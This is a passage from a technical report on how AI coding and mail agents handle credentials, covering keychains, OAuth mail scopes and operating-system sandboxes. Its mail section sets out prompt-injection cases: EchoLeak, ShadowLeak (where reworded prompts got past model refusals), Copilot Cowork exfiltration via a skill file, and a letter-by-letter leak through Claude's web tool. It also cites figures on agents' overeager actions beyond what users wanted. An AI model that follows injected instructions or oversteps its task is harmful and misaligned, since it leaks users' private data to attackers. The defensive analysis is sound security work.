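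Suppose a developer's environment contains GITHUB_TOKEN, DB_PASSWORD and DATABASE_URL, where the last is an address that includes a password. If commands inherit the full environment and the standard filter is on, Codex removes GITHUB_TOKEN but keeps the other two, because their names contain none of the filter's three words. If the developer chooses the core set, commands receive none of the three, because that set includes only basics such as the home folder, the user name and the places to look for programs.

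This protects only the commands. Vaughan found that the policy didn't apply to the shell snapshots, which Codex creates separately.

Claude Code has a setting that removes credentials from the environment of shell commands, local MCP servers and hooks, which are scripts that run at fixed points in a session. According to Anthropic, it recognises credentials by the variable's name or value, so it may catch a key whose name doesn't suggest a credential. It leaves GitHub tokens in place, probably because many development commands need them.

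The user normally has to turn this setting on. But Anthropic's tool for running Claude Code in GitHub's automated workflows turns it on automatically when the owner lets people without write access to the repository trigger the agent, which means a stranger may be writing the agent's instructions.

Bernstein, a tool that starts coding agents, uses an allowlist for environment variables. It passes each agent a basic set plus the ones listed for that agent, such as OpenAI's key for Codex, and drops the rest. It therefore drops a database password, whatever the variable is called, unless the user has listed it. This is safer than trying to recognise secrets, but a build that needs an unlisted token will fail until someone adds it. The agent still receives its own provider's key.

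A variable removed from a command's environment may still be in the agent's main process, and on Linux a program can usually read the environment of another program under the same account. The shell may also be able to open the file that the variable came from. Filtering still prevents most accidents, such as a test that prints its environment into a log, and stops a careless or malicious package that looks only at its own variables.

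### How system keychains decide who may read

A keychain is an operating system's encrypted store for secrets. The user's login password usually unlocks it. While it is locked, a thief who has the disk or a backup service that has a copy holds only encrypted data. Another user can't open it by logging in to a different account.

Keeping tokens in the system keychain also protects them when configuration files are copied. Grafana Labs' *Keychain credential storage* describes how gcx, the company's command-line tool, puts the token in the keychain and only a reference to it in the configuration file. The tool ties the reference to that file's location and to the service the token is for, so a copy of the file elsewhere can't be used to access the token. A developer could commit the file by mistake without exposing the token.

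Once the user has logged in, the protection depends on the operating system. For each entry, macOS keeps a list of the programs that may read it and identifies them by their code signatures, the cryptographic marks that developers put on their programs. If any other program requests the entry, macOS prompts the user to allow or deny the request.

Windows Credential Manager encrypts entries with keys tied to the user's account. It does not restrict ordinary entries to specific programs, so any program running under the account can retrieve them.

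Linux desktops generally use the Secret Service, an interface to credential stores such as GNOME Keyring. The desktop unlocks the store when the user logs in, and GNOME Keyring then lets other programs in the session read its entries without a prompt. The keychain therefore gives little protection against an agent with shell access on Windows or a typical Linux desktop.

macOS does better, but its prompts are weaker than they look. MajorsHouse's *Claude Code Keychain Prompt Keeps Reappearing on macOS (ACL Invalidation)* (2026), a troubleshooting article, deals with a prompt that says "security" wants to access Claude Code's credentials. Here "security" is the name of macOS's own command for managing keychains. If the user clicks "Always Allow", she gives permission to that command, and another program that runs it may be able to get the credentials without a new prompt.

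The article also reports that the prompt can come back after the user clicks "Always Allow", for example because the program's signature has changed, as can happen after an update. Users who see the same prompt repeatedly are unlikely to read it carefully. One workaround in the article is to keep the credentials in a plaintext file, which stops the prompts but also removes the keychain's protection.

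Other programs already read Claude Code's stored login for harmless reasons. For example, ai_usagebar shows how much of a Claude subscription has been used. It reads the login from Claude Code's plaintext file, or from the login keychain on a Mac without that file.

A keychain's list of permitted programs can't distinguish between parts of the same program, such as VS Code's extensions. VS Code encrypts the extensions' secrets and keeps the encryption key in the system keychain. Netwrix points out that the extensions run without a sandbox and with the same permissions, so a malicious one can get the key and decrypt the others' secrets.

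### Secrets that leave the keychain

A program has to take a token out of the keychain to use it, and how it then handles the token can undo much of the keychain's protection. Oliveira and Fiser wanted to connect Claude Desktop to Jira, a tool for tracking work, without leaving the Jira key in a file. They found no way to make Claude Desktop fetch a secret from the keychain, so they wrote a wrapper, a small program that Claude Desktop starts instead of the server that connects it to Jira. The wrapper reads the key from the keychain, starts the server in a container and passes it the key as an environment variable.

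A wrapper that retrieves the key keeps it out of the configuration file and gives it to only one server. But the key is still in that server's environment, so a malicious server would have it. The agent's shell might also run the wrapper's retrieval command, since the shell runs with the same user's rights.

Astrix released a similar wrapper that takes the secret from Amazon's cloud secret store. The wrapper keeps the secret off the disk but leaves it exposed in the running server's environment, although ReversingLabs writes that no exposed secrets remain on the machine. The wrapper's advantage over a local keychain is that the user has to log in to Amazon periodically, so malware on the laptop can fetch the secret only while that login is valid.

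Some programs print their stored secrets on request. GitHub's command-line tool, gh, keeps its token in the system keychain by default, which Oliveira and Fiser praise, but it also has a command that prints the token for other tools to use. According to GitHub's documentation, its Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the terminal, uses gh's token this way when it finds no other login. Other programs under the same account can run the command too. The keychain checks whether gh may read the token, but gh doesn't check who is running it or why, which makes it a confused deputy much like Hardy's compiler.

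### What three coding agents do

The main coding agents have different defaults for storing tokens. Claude Code uses the system keychain only on macOS. OpenAI's *Authentication* lists three settings for Codex: "file", "keyring" and "auto", which uses the keychain if there is one. Copilot CLI uses the keychain by default on macOS, Windows and Linux.

| Agent | macOS | Windows | Linux | If the keychain doesn't work |
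|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Keychain | Plaintext file in the user's profile folder | Plaintext file, mode 0600 | Uses a plaintext file on macOS, mode 0600 |
| Codex | Keychain or plaintext file, depending on the setting | Same choice | Same choice | Uses a plaintext file if the setting is "auto" |
| Copilot CLI | Keychain | Credential Manager | GNOME Keyring or KWallet | Offers to use a plaintext file |

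The plaintext file where Claude Code stores its login on Linux can also contain access tokens for remote MCP servers. SecretSpec found them there after connecting version 2.1.257 to several such servers. The file's mode was 0600, as Anthropic promises, but SecretSpec objects that Anthropic describes the tokens as "stored securely", which most people would take to mean more than file permissions. SecretSpec has a product to sell here, but anyone with Claude Code on Linux can check the finding. Codex has a separate setting that puts MCP tokens in the keychain.

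On Linux, storing tokens in a keychain instead of a plaintext file would protect them from a backup service or someone who steals the disk, but a program running in the developer's unlocked session could probably read them either way. Trail of Bits still calls keychains "far preferable" to plaintext files, even files that only the owner can read. That seems right, because tokens commonly leak through copied files and moving them to the keychain takes little effort.

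Netwrix's survey covers 14 tools. ChatGPT's desktop application mostly keeps credentials in the operating system's credential stores, while the coding assistant Continue.dev keeps API keys in a plaintext file unless the user sets up environment variables. Netwrix sells security software, and the survey's author assigned the "critical" and "high" ratings. The list of file locations is more useful than the ratings because users can check it against their own machines.

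An agent may also use a different token from the one in the keychain. Copilot CLI checks three environment variables before the keychain, and GitHub warns that a variable "silently overrides a stored OAuth token". If a developer has set one of these variables to a token with wide access for another tool, Copilot will use that token even if she logged in with a narrower one. Claude Code also gives priority to an API key in the environment, but in an interactive session it asks for approval the first time.

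### Machines where nobody logs in

Developers often run agents on remote servers, in containers, or in continuous integration, where a service automatically tests every code change. A keychain that opens with the user's login is awkward in these settings because the machine may have no keychain, or nobody may be present to unlock it.

If a developer connects to her Mac over SSH, the keychain may be locked, and Claude Code then writes her login to a plaintext file. Anthropic documents how to move the login back into the keychain, but a user who doesn't know about the file won't look for the instructions.

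According to GitHub's guide to logging in, Copilot CLI prompts the user before it stores the token in a plaintext file on a server without a keychain. GitHub's *Command-line commands* mentions the same fallback but not the prompt. For an unattended job, GitHub recommends an environment variable, since nobody is there to answer the prompt.

OpenAI also tells Codex users to switch from the keychain to file storage before running automated jobs that need a ChatGPT login. It limits this method to trusted private machines, with each copy of the login file used by only one machine or one sequence of jobs. For most automation, it recommends an API key instead. Users can log in to Codex on a remote machine by logging in on a laptop and copying the plaintext login file across. OpenAI warns them to treat that file like a password.

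Claude Code offers a token that lasts a year. Anthropic's *Authentication* tells users to copy it from the terminal and set it as an environment variable wherever they need it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the token permits only requests to the model and can't open a Remote Control session. This contradicts Netwrix's claim that a thief with the token could run commands on any machine where it is in use. A thief could use up the owner's subscription for up to a year, but could not take over the owner's computer with the token alone.

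Unattended machines often have the weakest token storage, and they also run agents with the least supervision. A tool that can't reach a keychain would be safer if it stored the token only after the user explicitly chose a plaintext file. Claude Code and the "auto" setting in Codex instead fall back to a plaintext file so that login still works. This is more convenient, but the user may still believe the token is encrypted.

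### Thefts by programs running as the user

Malware running under the user's account has stolen tokens from developers' machines. In August 2025, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a popular JavaScript build tool, to the npm package registry. Installing one ran a script with the developer's own permissions. The script collected SSH keys, .env files and tokens for GitHub and npm, and posted them to a public repository it created in the victim's GitHub account. It also looked for coding agents on the machine, including Claude Code, and tried to use them to search for more files.

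The script got the GitHub token by running gh's command for printing it, so a victim who kept the token in the keychain could lose it as easily as one who kept it in a file. Mode 0600 would not have protected the other files, because the script ran as their owner.

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer and connects to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Slack. In February 2026, the security company Hudson Rock reported that an infostealer, a type of malware that collects passwords and other valuable files, had taken a user's OpenClaw configuration, including the token that controls access to the agent. The malware appeared to have no code specific to OpenClaw and to have collected the files in a broad search of the disk.

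According to Netwrix's survey, OpenClaw keeps its login tokens, API keys and main configuration in plaintext under one folder in the user's home directory, and doesn't use the system keychain by default. This is why a broad sweep was enough. To replace the secrets with references to an outside store and remove the existing plaintext values, users have to run a separate command. According to a bug report cited in the survey, OpenClaw hides secrets when the agent requests the configuration through the proper tool, but an agent with a shell can print the files.

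A keychain would probably have made the OpenClaw theft less damaging, because malware that only copies files would have found references to the tokens instead of the tokens themselves. It would have helped much less against the Nx attack, whose script could get a token from a program that had access to it. Attackers can add that step for other tools, so the keychain's advantage over a plaintext file may shrink. Short-lived tokens would limit how long a stolen copy is useful, but would not stop a program from stealing it.

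To keep a token from the agent's shell, the system has to treat the shell differently from the user's other programs. A sandbox can do this only if it blocks the right files. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warns that sandboxed commands can read the SSH key folder and the AWS credentials file by default, so the user has to block access to them.

*Secure agent setup*, from the Apache Software Foundation's open-source project Apache Magpie, describes a stricter arrangement. The setup blocks the agent's file tool and sandboxed commands from the folder where gh keeps its settings and any plaintext token. It runs gh outside the sandbox, so the agent can use GitHub without reading that folder. Since gh has a command that prints its token, the user also needs a rule that stops the agent from running it.

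## Giving an agent a mailbox, 2025 to 2026

A keychain controls which programs can read a token but not what the token permits, and a mail token usually permits a great deal. For the invoice job, the developer wants her agent to read messages from about a dozen clients and leave reminders in her drafts folder. Neither Google nor Microsoft offers a permission that covers only this. The designer of the mail tool has to add the missing limits, which work only if the agent can't bypass the tool.

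### Why mail is harder to limit than a folder

The developer decides which files go into her invoices folder, but anyone who knows her address can put a message in her mailbox. Spam filters look for malware and familiar kinds of fraud, so they may miss a few polite sentences meant for an AI assistant.

Mail also gives the agent a way to send data out. A file tool limited to one folder can damage the contents but can't pass them to an outsider, whereas a mail tool with permission to send can deliver them to any address under the user's name. The security company PromptArmor describes how Microsoft's office agent, Copilot Cowork, can read text written by an attacker when it sorts an inbox, and can also send mail as the user.

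A program that reads a user's new mail can often get into her other accounts, even if she has never given it a password, because the mailbox also holds credentials for those accounts. When somebody forgets a password, most services email the account's owner a link, and whoever opens it can choose a new password. Many services also email a one-time code at login.

Anyone can request a password reset by entering the developer's address on a service's login page, so the reset message doesn't have to be in the mailbox already. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives the example of an email that asks an assistant to forward its owner's password resets to a stranger and then delete them. Reset links and codes usually expire within hours, so the newest mail is the most dangerous. The developer can reduce the risk by protecting her important accounts with an authenticator app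 or a hardware key, neither of which depends on the mailbox.

### Permissions from Google and Microsoft, and IMAP passwords

When a user connects an agent to her mailbox through OAuth, the provider shows her the scopes the agent has requested. A scope is a named set of operations that the access token permits. The table covers the main Gmail scopes in Google's documentation and their counterparts in Microsoft's documentation for Graph, its interface to Outlook mail and other services. The last row is for a password used with IMAP, an older standard that mail programs use to read and organise a mailbox.

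| Permission | Read received mail | Write drafts | Send | Delete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail metadata | Headers and labels only | No | No | No |
| Gmail readonly | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gmail compose | No | Yes | Yes | Drafts only |
| Gmail send | No | No | Yes | No |
| Gmail modify | Yes | Yes | Yes | To the trash |
| Gmail full access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Permanently |
| Microsoft Mail.ReadBasic | No bodies, previews or attachments | No | No | No |
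| Microsoft Mail.Read | Yes | No | No | No |
| Microsoft Mail.ReadWrite | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft Mail.Send | No | No | Yes | No |
| IMAP password | Yes | Yes | Usually, through the related standard SMTP | Yes |

None of these permissions limits access by label, sender or date. Gmail's "labels" scope only lets a program see and edit the labels themselves. So an agent that needs twelve clients' messages from the past three months has to get permission to read the whole mailbox, including password-reset links.

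With the metadata and ReadBasic permissions, the agent can't read message bodies, which contain most password reset links and most of the places where an attacker could hide instructions. It can still read subject lines, where some services put one-time codes. It also couldn't do most of the invoice job, because it couldn't read what a client wrote about a late payment.

Both companies offer some narrower access, but not the kind the developer needs. Google has scopes for add-ons, small programs that run inside Gmail, but these scopes grant access only while the add-on is running or the user is interacting with it. Microsoft lets administrators restrict an app to specific mailboxes when it runs without a signed-in user. This can keep a company's app from reading every employee's mail, but it doesn't limit which messages the app can read within a mailbox.

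Google ranks its scopes by sensitivity and reviews apps that request the more sensitive ones. It puts reading mail in the strictest class, "restricted", and send-only access in the class below. An app that stores restricted data on its own servers must also pass a security assessment. These reviews may screen out careless or dishonest developers, but they can't detect when an approved agent has read a hostile email.

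An IMAP password has no scopes. The standard lets a program open a folder in read-only mode, but the program chooses that mode, so this protects only against accidental changes. Logging in through OAuth doesn't narrow IMAP access to Gmail either, because Google's *Restricted Scopes* places any use of IMAP, SMTP or POP3 under the full-access scope. A tool that uses IMAP to fetch three Gmail messages therefore needs a token that can permanently delete every message in the account.

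### Drafting without sending

The developer wants to review each reminder before it goes out. Microsoft's permissions let her enforce this, because Mail.ReadWrite lets an agent create drafts but "does not include permission to send mail". If she grants it without Mail.Send, Microsoft's servers will refuse to send mail with the resulting token, whichever program uses it.

Unique's *Outlook Semantic MCP* documents an MCP server that connects agents to Outlook. The server requests Mail.ReadWrite to read messages and create drafts, but leaves out Mail.Send so that the user has to send each draft herself in Outlook. Unique says that no narrower permission would do, which is true of the permissions Microsoft offers. But Mail.ReadWrite also permits deletion, which neither reading nor drafting requires, so it would have allowed an accident like the inbox deletion of February 2026, discussed in "Limiting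 how much content a tool returns, 2025 to 2026".

According to a third-party copy of the Graph permission list, Microsoft has a separate permission, *Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite*, for changing the contents of messages that are no longer drafts, and it requires an administrator's consent. An agent that could rewrite received mail could alter the amount a client had agreed to pay, and the developer might have no other record of the original figure.

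Gmail has no scope that allows drafting without sending. The compose, modify and full-access scopes all allow both, as does the drafting scope for add-ons. A tool can request the compose scope and give the model no function for sending, but then only the tool's code prevents the agent from sending mail. If the agent has a shell and finds the token, it can send mail by calling the Gmail API directly.

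A Gmail user running the invoice job would do better to grant the agent only the readonly scope and have it save its reminders as text files in the output folder. She then has to paste each reminder into a message herself, which is tolerable for five clients but tedious for forty.

She should also refuse any request for permission to change mailbox settings unless the job requires it. Microsoft's version of this permission, MailboxSettings.ReadWrite, also doesn't allow sending mail, but many mail systems let a user create a rule that forwards incoming messages to another address. An agent that can add such a rule may be able to pass on messages without sending anything itself.

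### Limits in the mail tool

The designer of a mail tool can add a search filter that attaches fixed conditions to every search the agent makes. For example, the developer could label her clients' messages "clients" and have the tool return only those. The tool must apply the same condition when the agent opens a message by its identifier or requests a whole conversation. Otherwise, the agent could get mail that the filter excludes from searches.

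A filter that hides messages with "password reset" in the subject will miss those that are worded differently or written in another language. A list of permitted senders is safer, although attackers can sometimes forge an address, and an intruder who has taken over a client's account will pass the check. A tool could also withhold mail that is less than a few hours old, which would keep most login codes and reset links that still work from the agent. The delay would matter little to an agent handling overdue invoices, but one meant to answer urgent messages could not do its job.

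A recipient allowlist limits where the agent can send mail. The tool has to check the To, Cc and Bcc fields and the actual destination of a reply, because a sender can have replies go to a different address from their own. If the developer's list contained only her clients' addresses, her agent could still send one client another's invoice, but it couldn't send an invoice to a stranger.

Google's and Microsoft's servers don't enforce the filter or the allowlist through the token. They check only that the token is valid and permits reading or sending, so an agent that gets hold of it can bypass both. A company's administrator can often block outside recipients on the mail server itself, but the block also applies to the employee if the agent uses the same account.

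Another common limit is to require the user's approval, either by having her review drafts or by prompting her before each message goes out. People are not very reliable at this. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a collection of his blog posts, reports a study that Anthropic published in August 2026. The experimenters replaced one permission prompt in a coding session with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers refused it. The developer may do better with a short reminder to a client she knows, since she has a good idea of what it should contain. But she will see only the text on her screen and would miss, for example, an image too small to notice.

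Designers can also split the job between two agents, one that reads the mail but cannot send anything and one that sends reminders but never sees the mail. The provider can enforce much of this split if each agent has its own token, such as Mail.Read for one and Mail.Send for the other. The program that connects them must then restrict what passes between them. A client's name from a fixed list, an invoice number and an amount leave little room for a hidden instruction, but a summary in the first agent's own words may repeat an instruction from the mail. The split also fails if both agents have a shell under the same account and can read each other's tokens.

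With a dedicated mailbox, the developer can come close to limiting the agent by sender, which the scopes don't allow. She opens a second account for the agent and sets a rule in her own mailbox that forwards messages from her clients to it. The agent's token covers only the second account, so the provider will refuse it access to any other mail. Reset links stay out as long as she doesn't use the new address to register for anything and the forwarding rule doesn't match them. The agent won't see older messages unless she copies them across, and the rule won't forward messages that a client sends from a new address. Even so, this is probably the best choice for a monthly job, because it doesn't rely on the agent's tools to enforce the boundary.

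### EchoLeak and ShadowLeak

Two flaws made public in 2025 let an outsider take data from a mailbox through an agent that only had to read it. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses the earlier one, which affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office programs. Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it privately. Microsoft fixed it on its servers in May and published an advisory on 11 June.

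Copilot could read the user's mail and any files the user could open, but it couldn't send email. The attacker sent the victim a message containing instructions for Copilot. When the victim later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot retrieved that message along with internal documents. It then followed the instructions and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The victim's program loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker's server.

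Three checks should have prevented this. A prompt-injection classifier missed the message because it read like an ordinary business request. A filter that removes outside links from Copilot's answers didn't recognise one way of writing a link. The browser blocked images from sites outside its permitted list, but that list included a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses on request.

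According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft now strips links of that form and embedded images from outside content, and has reportedly added options to exclude external messages from the material Copilot uses in some settings. Microsoft reported no attacks on customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

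Removing permission to send would have made no difference, since Copilot never had it. A permission limited to mail from colleagues would have kept the attacker's message from reaching the model, but Graph has no such permission. Giving Copilot access to mail but not files would have reduced the loss, but users would have lost much of what they use Copilot for.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes a Copilot flaw that predates EchoLeak, discovered in February 2024 and fixed that July. A phishing email led Copilot to search the inbox and hide the results in a link. Reddy and Gujral therefore seem to overstate when they call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection that could take data out of a product in real use. The earlier attack did require the victim to click the link, whereas EchoLeak needed only an ordinary question to Copilot.

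The other flaw affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour gathering material for a report. *ShadowLeak*, by Radware, the security company that found the flaw, describes an attack on users who connect the agent to Gmail and let it browse the web. An email with instructions in invisible text could make the agent find personal details elsewhere in the inbox, put them in a web address and open it. Radware reports that the final version of its attack succeeded every time in repeated tests, but doesn't say how many tests it ran.

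The model refused Radware's early attempts, and it sometimes searched for a suspicious address instead of opening it. These safeguards depended on the model's judgement, and Radware eventually found wording that got past them. ChatGPT limited which sites it would display images from, but Radware found no comparable limit on the addresses the agent could open. The agent also ran on OpenAI's servers, so the request never passed through the victim's browser or her employer's network, where monitoring software might have caught it.

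Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware. OpenAI acknowledged the report on 3 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* dates the public disclosure to 18 September.

A read-only Gmail scope would not have stopped ShadowLeak, because the data left through the browser. A date limit might also have failed, because in Radware's example the user asks for research on that day's emails, which would include a hostile message that arrived the same day. A list of permitted senders would have worked better. Removing the agent's web access while it read the mail would have closed this route, but the user could then not have combined her mail with web material in one request.

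### A mail server that copied outgoing messages

In the third case of 2025, the tool itself was malicious, so no prompt injection was needed. Companies use Postmark to send mail from their applications, such as receipts and password resets. Someone published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm that let agents send mail through Postmark. Postmark's *Security Alert* says that the company had no part in the package, which worked normally for 15 versions. From version 1.0.16, the package secretly sent a copy of every outgoing message to an outside server.

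ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025 and attributes the copying to one added line of code. The security company Koi noticed the change and published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*. Koi says the copied mail included password resets and invoices. Companies send such messages to their customers, so many of the victims may never have heard of the package.

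Koi reports 1,500 downloads a week, while ThaiCERT reports a total of just over 1,643. Neither figure is a count of users, because automated systems may download the same package many times. The Stack reports that the package disappeared from npm after Koi contacted its developer. Installed copies remained, so users had to delete them and replace any credentials that might have leaked.

A narrower scope would not have prevented the copying. The server's job was to send mail, so even the narrowest permission for that job would have let it add a recipient. The attacker wrote the tool, so a recipient allowlist would have worked only if it ran somewhere else, such as on the mail service's own servers. For a personal mailbox, a server with Mail.ReadWrite but not Mail.Send could have added the hidden recipient only to a draft, where the user might have noticed it.

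Scope limited what the attacker could get, because a server that can only send mail can copy only the mail that passes through it. If the same developer had offered a Gmail server and requested full access, one added line of code might also have exposed years of received mail.

### Willison's three conditions and read-only mail

Five days after Microsoft's EchoLeak advisory, Willison argued that an attacker can steal data through an agent that has access to private data, reads content an attacker could have written, and can communicate externally. He calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". He lists EchoLeak among three recent examples and adds 14 earlier ones, from 2023 to early 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Slack and others.

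Willison argues that no model reliably resists prompt injection. He distrusts products that promise to detect "95% of attacks", since an attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through, and advises users to remove one of the three conditions instead. Vendors usually fix a reported flaw by blocking the route through which data could leave, but they can't do this for a user who has combined tools from several makers.

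Read-only mail access is a useful test of this advice because it sounds harmless but already meets two of the three conditions. The mailbox contains private data, and strangers can write to it. Removing either condition while keeping the agent's access would require a filter that the providers' scopes lack. The user's safety from theft therefore depends on the third condition, and the mail permission doesn't limit what else the agent can do.

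In both EchoLeak and ShadowLeak, the outward channel came from the program around the mailbox. A chat window that loads images from the web is enough to provide one, as is a browsing tool, a shell with network access or a second MCP server that can post messages. A developer could grant permissions that are each reasonable on their own and still end up with all three conditions, so she has to consider everything the agent can reach in the same session.

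Willison's conditions concern only theft, so an agent with read-only mail access and no outward channel can still cause harm. If someone impersonates a client and writes that an invoice has been paid, the agent may leave that client out of the reminders, and the developer loses money without any data leaving her laptop. Postmark-mcp is also an exception, because the theft required no hostile content for the model to read. Removing one of the three conditions protects well against an outsider who steals data by writing to the agent, but the user still needs to check the agent's work and know who made its tools.

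### Closing the outward channel in 2026

Later cases show how easily designers overlook ways for data to leave a system. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot Cowork asks for permission before it sends an email or a Teams message. In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* reported that the agent didn't ask when the only recipient was the user.

Even a message sent to oneself can leak data, because it can contain an image from an outside server. In PromptArmor's test, the user's program requested the image when she opened the message, and the request sent that server links that let anyone download her files. PromptArmor hid the instructions for the attack in a skill file, which contains reusable instructions that a user can find online and add to the agent. The attack succeeded in all five trials and also worked when PromptArmor selected Claude Opus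 4.7 as the model.

A mail tool with a recipient allowlist should therefore also limit content, for example to plain text without images. Removing permission to send mail would have closed the email route in Copilot Cowork but not the Teams one. PromptArmor considers the problem a risk of the product's design rather than a single bug. It suggests that administrators block downloads of sensitive files, which also prevents employees from opening those files in Word or Excel.

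OpenAI has restricted outbound traffic more directly. In June 2026 it began offering personal ChatGPT accounts Lockdown Mode, which limits outbound network requests. Willison welcomed it because it uses fixed rules and doesn't depend on a model's judgement. He also pointed out that it implies ChatGPT's default settings leave some room for data theft. OpenAI acknowledges that hostile instructions can still make an answer wrong, and recommends the mode mainly for people at higher risk because it disables useful functions.

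Fixed rules can have gaps too. Anthropic allowed Claude's web tool to open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned, so that the model couldn't invent an address with stolen text in it. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026, Willison described how Ayush Paul used this exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer, which Claude had remembered from earlier chats. Each link Claude chose revealed one letter. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

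Anthropic argues that its newest models have largely solved prompt injection in Claude Code. In a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of the 720 attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against three current Claude models running in "auto mode", where a classifier allows or blocks actions. Willison wants independent confirmation, and doubts that any such mode could catch a malicious package if the agent runs it by following a project's instructions.

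Zero successes in 720 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, even if the attempts were independent, and attackers can send millions of emails at almost no cost. The test also covered coding agents, not agents that read a personal inbox. A user who gives an agent her main mailbox is still safer if she blocks its web access while it reads.

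## Sandboxes enforced by the operating system, from October 2025

If a user blocks her agent's browsing tool while the agent reads her mail, the agent's shell can still open a web connection. Folder limits enforced by a tool have the same weakness, because the tool can check only the requests that go through it. A sandbox limits the process instead. When an agent runs a command in a sandbox, the kernel checks the files the command opens and the connections it makes, and applies the same limits to every program the command starts. The limits cover scripts the model wrote as well as standard commands.

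For years, browsers have used sandboxes enforced by the operating system. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the sandbox that Claude Code gained for its shell commands in October 2025. The code editor Cursor introduced one with version 2.0, according to Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*.

### Approval fatigue

Before the sandbox, Claude Code's main safeguard was user approval. It could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running most commands or using the network. Anthropic expected this to work because most users were developers who could read a shell command and judge its risk. But within weeks the company noticed that users were paying less attention to the prompts, and its usage data showed that they approved about 93% of them, according to its account of containing Claude.

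Most of a coding agent's requests are harmless, so even an attentive user would approve most of them, and the 93% figure doesn't prove that users were careless. The August 2026 study in which only 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command is better evidence of inattention. In Anthropic's data, experienced users turn on automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often while it works. They seem to have switched from checking each step to watching for signs that the agent is off course. This gets harder as the agent's commands grow longer, or when one person runs several agents.

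A sandbox reduces the number of approval prompts because a command that stays within its limits doesn't need approval. In Anthropic's internal use, prompts fell by 84%. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (Haugland, 2026) reports a smaller effect at Cursor, where sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Both figures measure interruptions, not safety. People may read prompts more carefully when they see fewer of them, but neither figure measures this.

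A company can also have a second model approve commands in the user's place. Claude Code's auto mode does this with a classifier that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent does more than the user wanted. The test in which all 720 attacks on auto mode failed measured prompt injection by outsiders, not overeager actions. Anthropic recommends using the classifier inside a sandbox. A sandbox that blocks a folder blocks it for every command, so it doesn't have to recognise which commands are dangerous, as the classifier does.

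### Bubblewrap and Landlock on Linux

Claude Code, Codex and the code editor Zed build their Linux sandboxes with bubblewrap, an open-source program that uses namespaces. This kernel feature gives a group of processes its own version of something the whole machine normally shares, such as the list of running processes or the network connections.

Before it runs a command, bubblewrap creates an empty file tree and mounts the permitted folders in it, each as read-only or writable. The command can access only the files in this tree. If the tree leaves out the developer's SSH folder, a program that looks for her keys gets the same error as if the folder didn't exist. Unlike chroot, which only changes which files a process can find, bubblewrap can also hide other processes and cut off the network, and an ordinary user can run it.

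A process in a new network namespace has no connection to outside networks. Claude Code gives it one route out, a local channel to a proxy that runs outside the sandbox and forwards requests only to approved domains.

Bubblewrap hides only the files that its caller leaves out of the sandbox's file tree. A coding agent can mount the entire disk read-only and then mount the project folder as writable over it. This prevents changes outside the project folder but hides no files, so a product that advertises bubblewrap may still let an agent read a user's keys.

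The limits also depend on which files exist when the sandbox starts. Zed normally prevents sandboxed commands from changing a project's .git folder, where the version control program Git keeps its data and settings. But Zed's *Sandboxing* warns that on Linux, a command with access to a folder that has no .git folder yet could create one.

Landlock, another Linux kernel feature, restricts a process without building a separate file tree. The process gives the kernel a list of folders and the operations it will need in each, and the kernel then blocks any other access that Landlock covers. The process can't lift this restriction, and its child processes inherit it. A command can't open files outside the permitted folders, but it may still be able to find out that a file exists and how large it is.

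Cursor combines Landlock with seccomp, a kernel feature that blocks selected system calls. Haugland explains that no existing open-source sandbox supported .cursorignore, a file in which users list what the agent must not touch. Cursor therefore covers each ignored file with a copy that sandboxed commands can't read or change. Finding these files is the slowest part of setting up the sandbox. Codex uses Landlock only on machines where its usual method doesn't work.

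### Seatbelt on macOS

Seatbelt has been part of macOS since 2007. Apple deprecated it in 2016, but Chrome and the coding agents still rely on it. The agent starts a command with a profile, a set of rules about which files and system functions the command and any processes it starts may use. The kernel applies the profile each time one of these processes tries to open a file.

Seatbelt rules can contain patterns, so a rule against writing to any folder called .git/hooks also covers folders that don't exist yet. This avoids the gap Zed describes on Linux. Seatbelt leaves the command's view of the disk unchanged, so a program can still see that a forbidden file exists but gets an error when it tries to open it.

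Sandboxed commands on a Mac also run alongside the user's other programs and could use system services to act for them. Zed lets them contact only the services that developers' tools need. It blocks services that can start programs outside the sandbox, read the clipboard or record sound.

Cursor considered three alternatives on the Mac. Apple's App Sandbox would have required Cursor to sign every program an agent might run. Containers would have limited the agent to Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory.

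### A virtual machine with one shared folder

Anthropic accepted the overhead of running Claude Cowork in a virtual machine because it couldn't expect office workers to judge shell commands. The virtual machine has its own kernel, disk and process list. It can access only two folders on the user's disk: the one the user chooses and one that holds Claude settings. The user's passwords and tokens stay in the host system's keychain.

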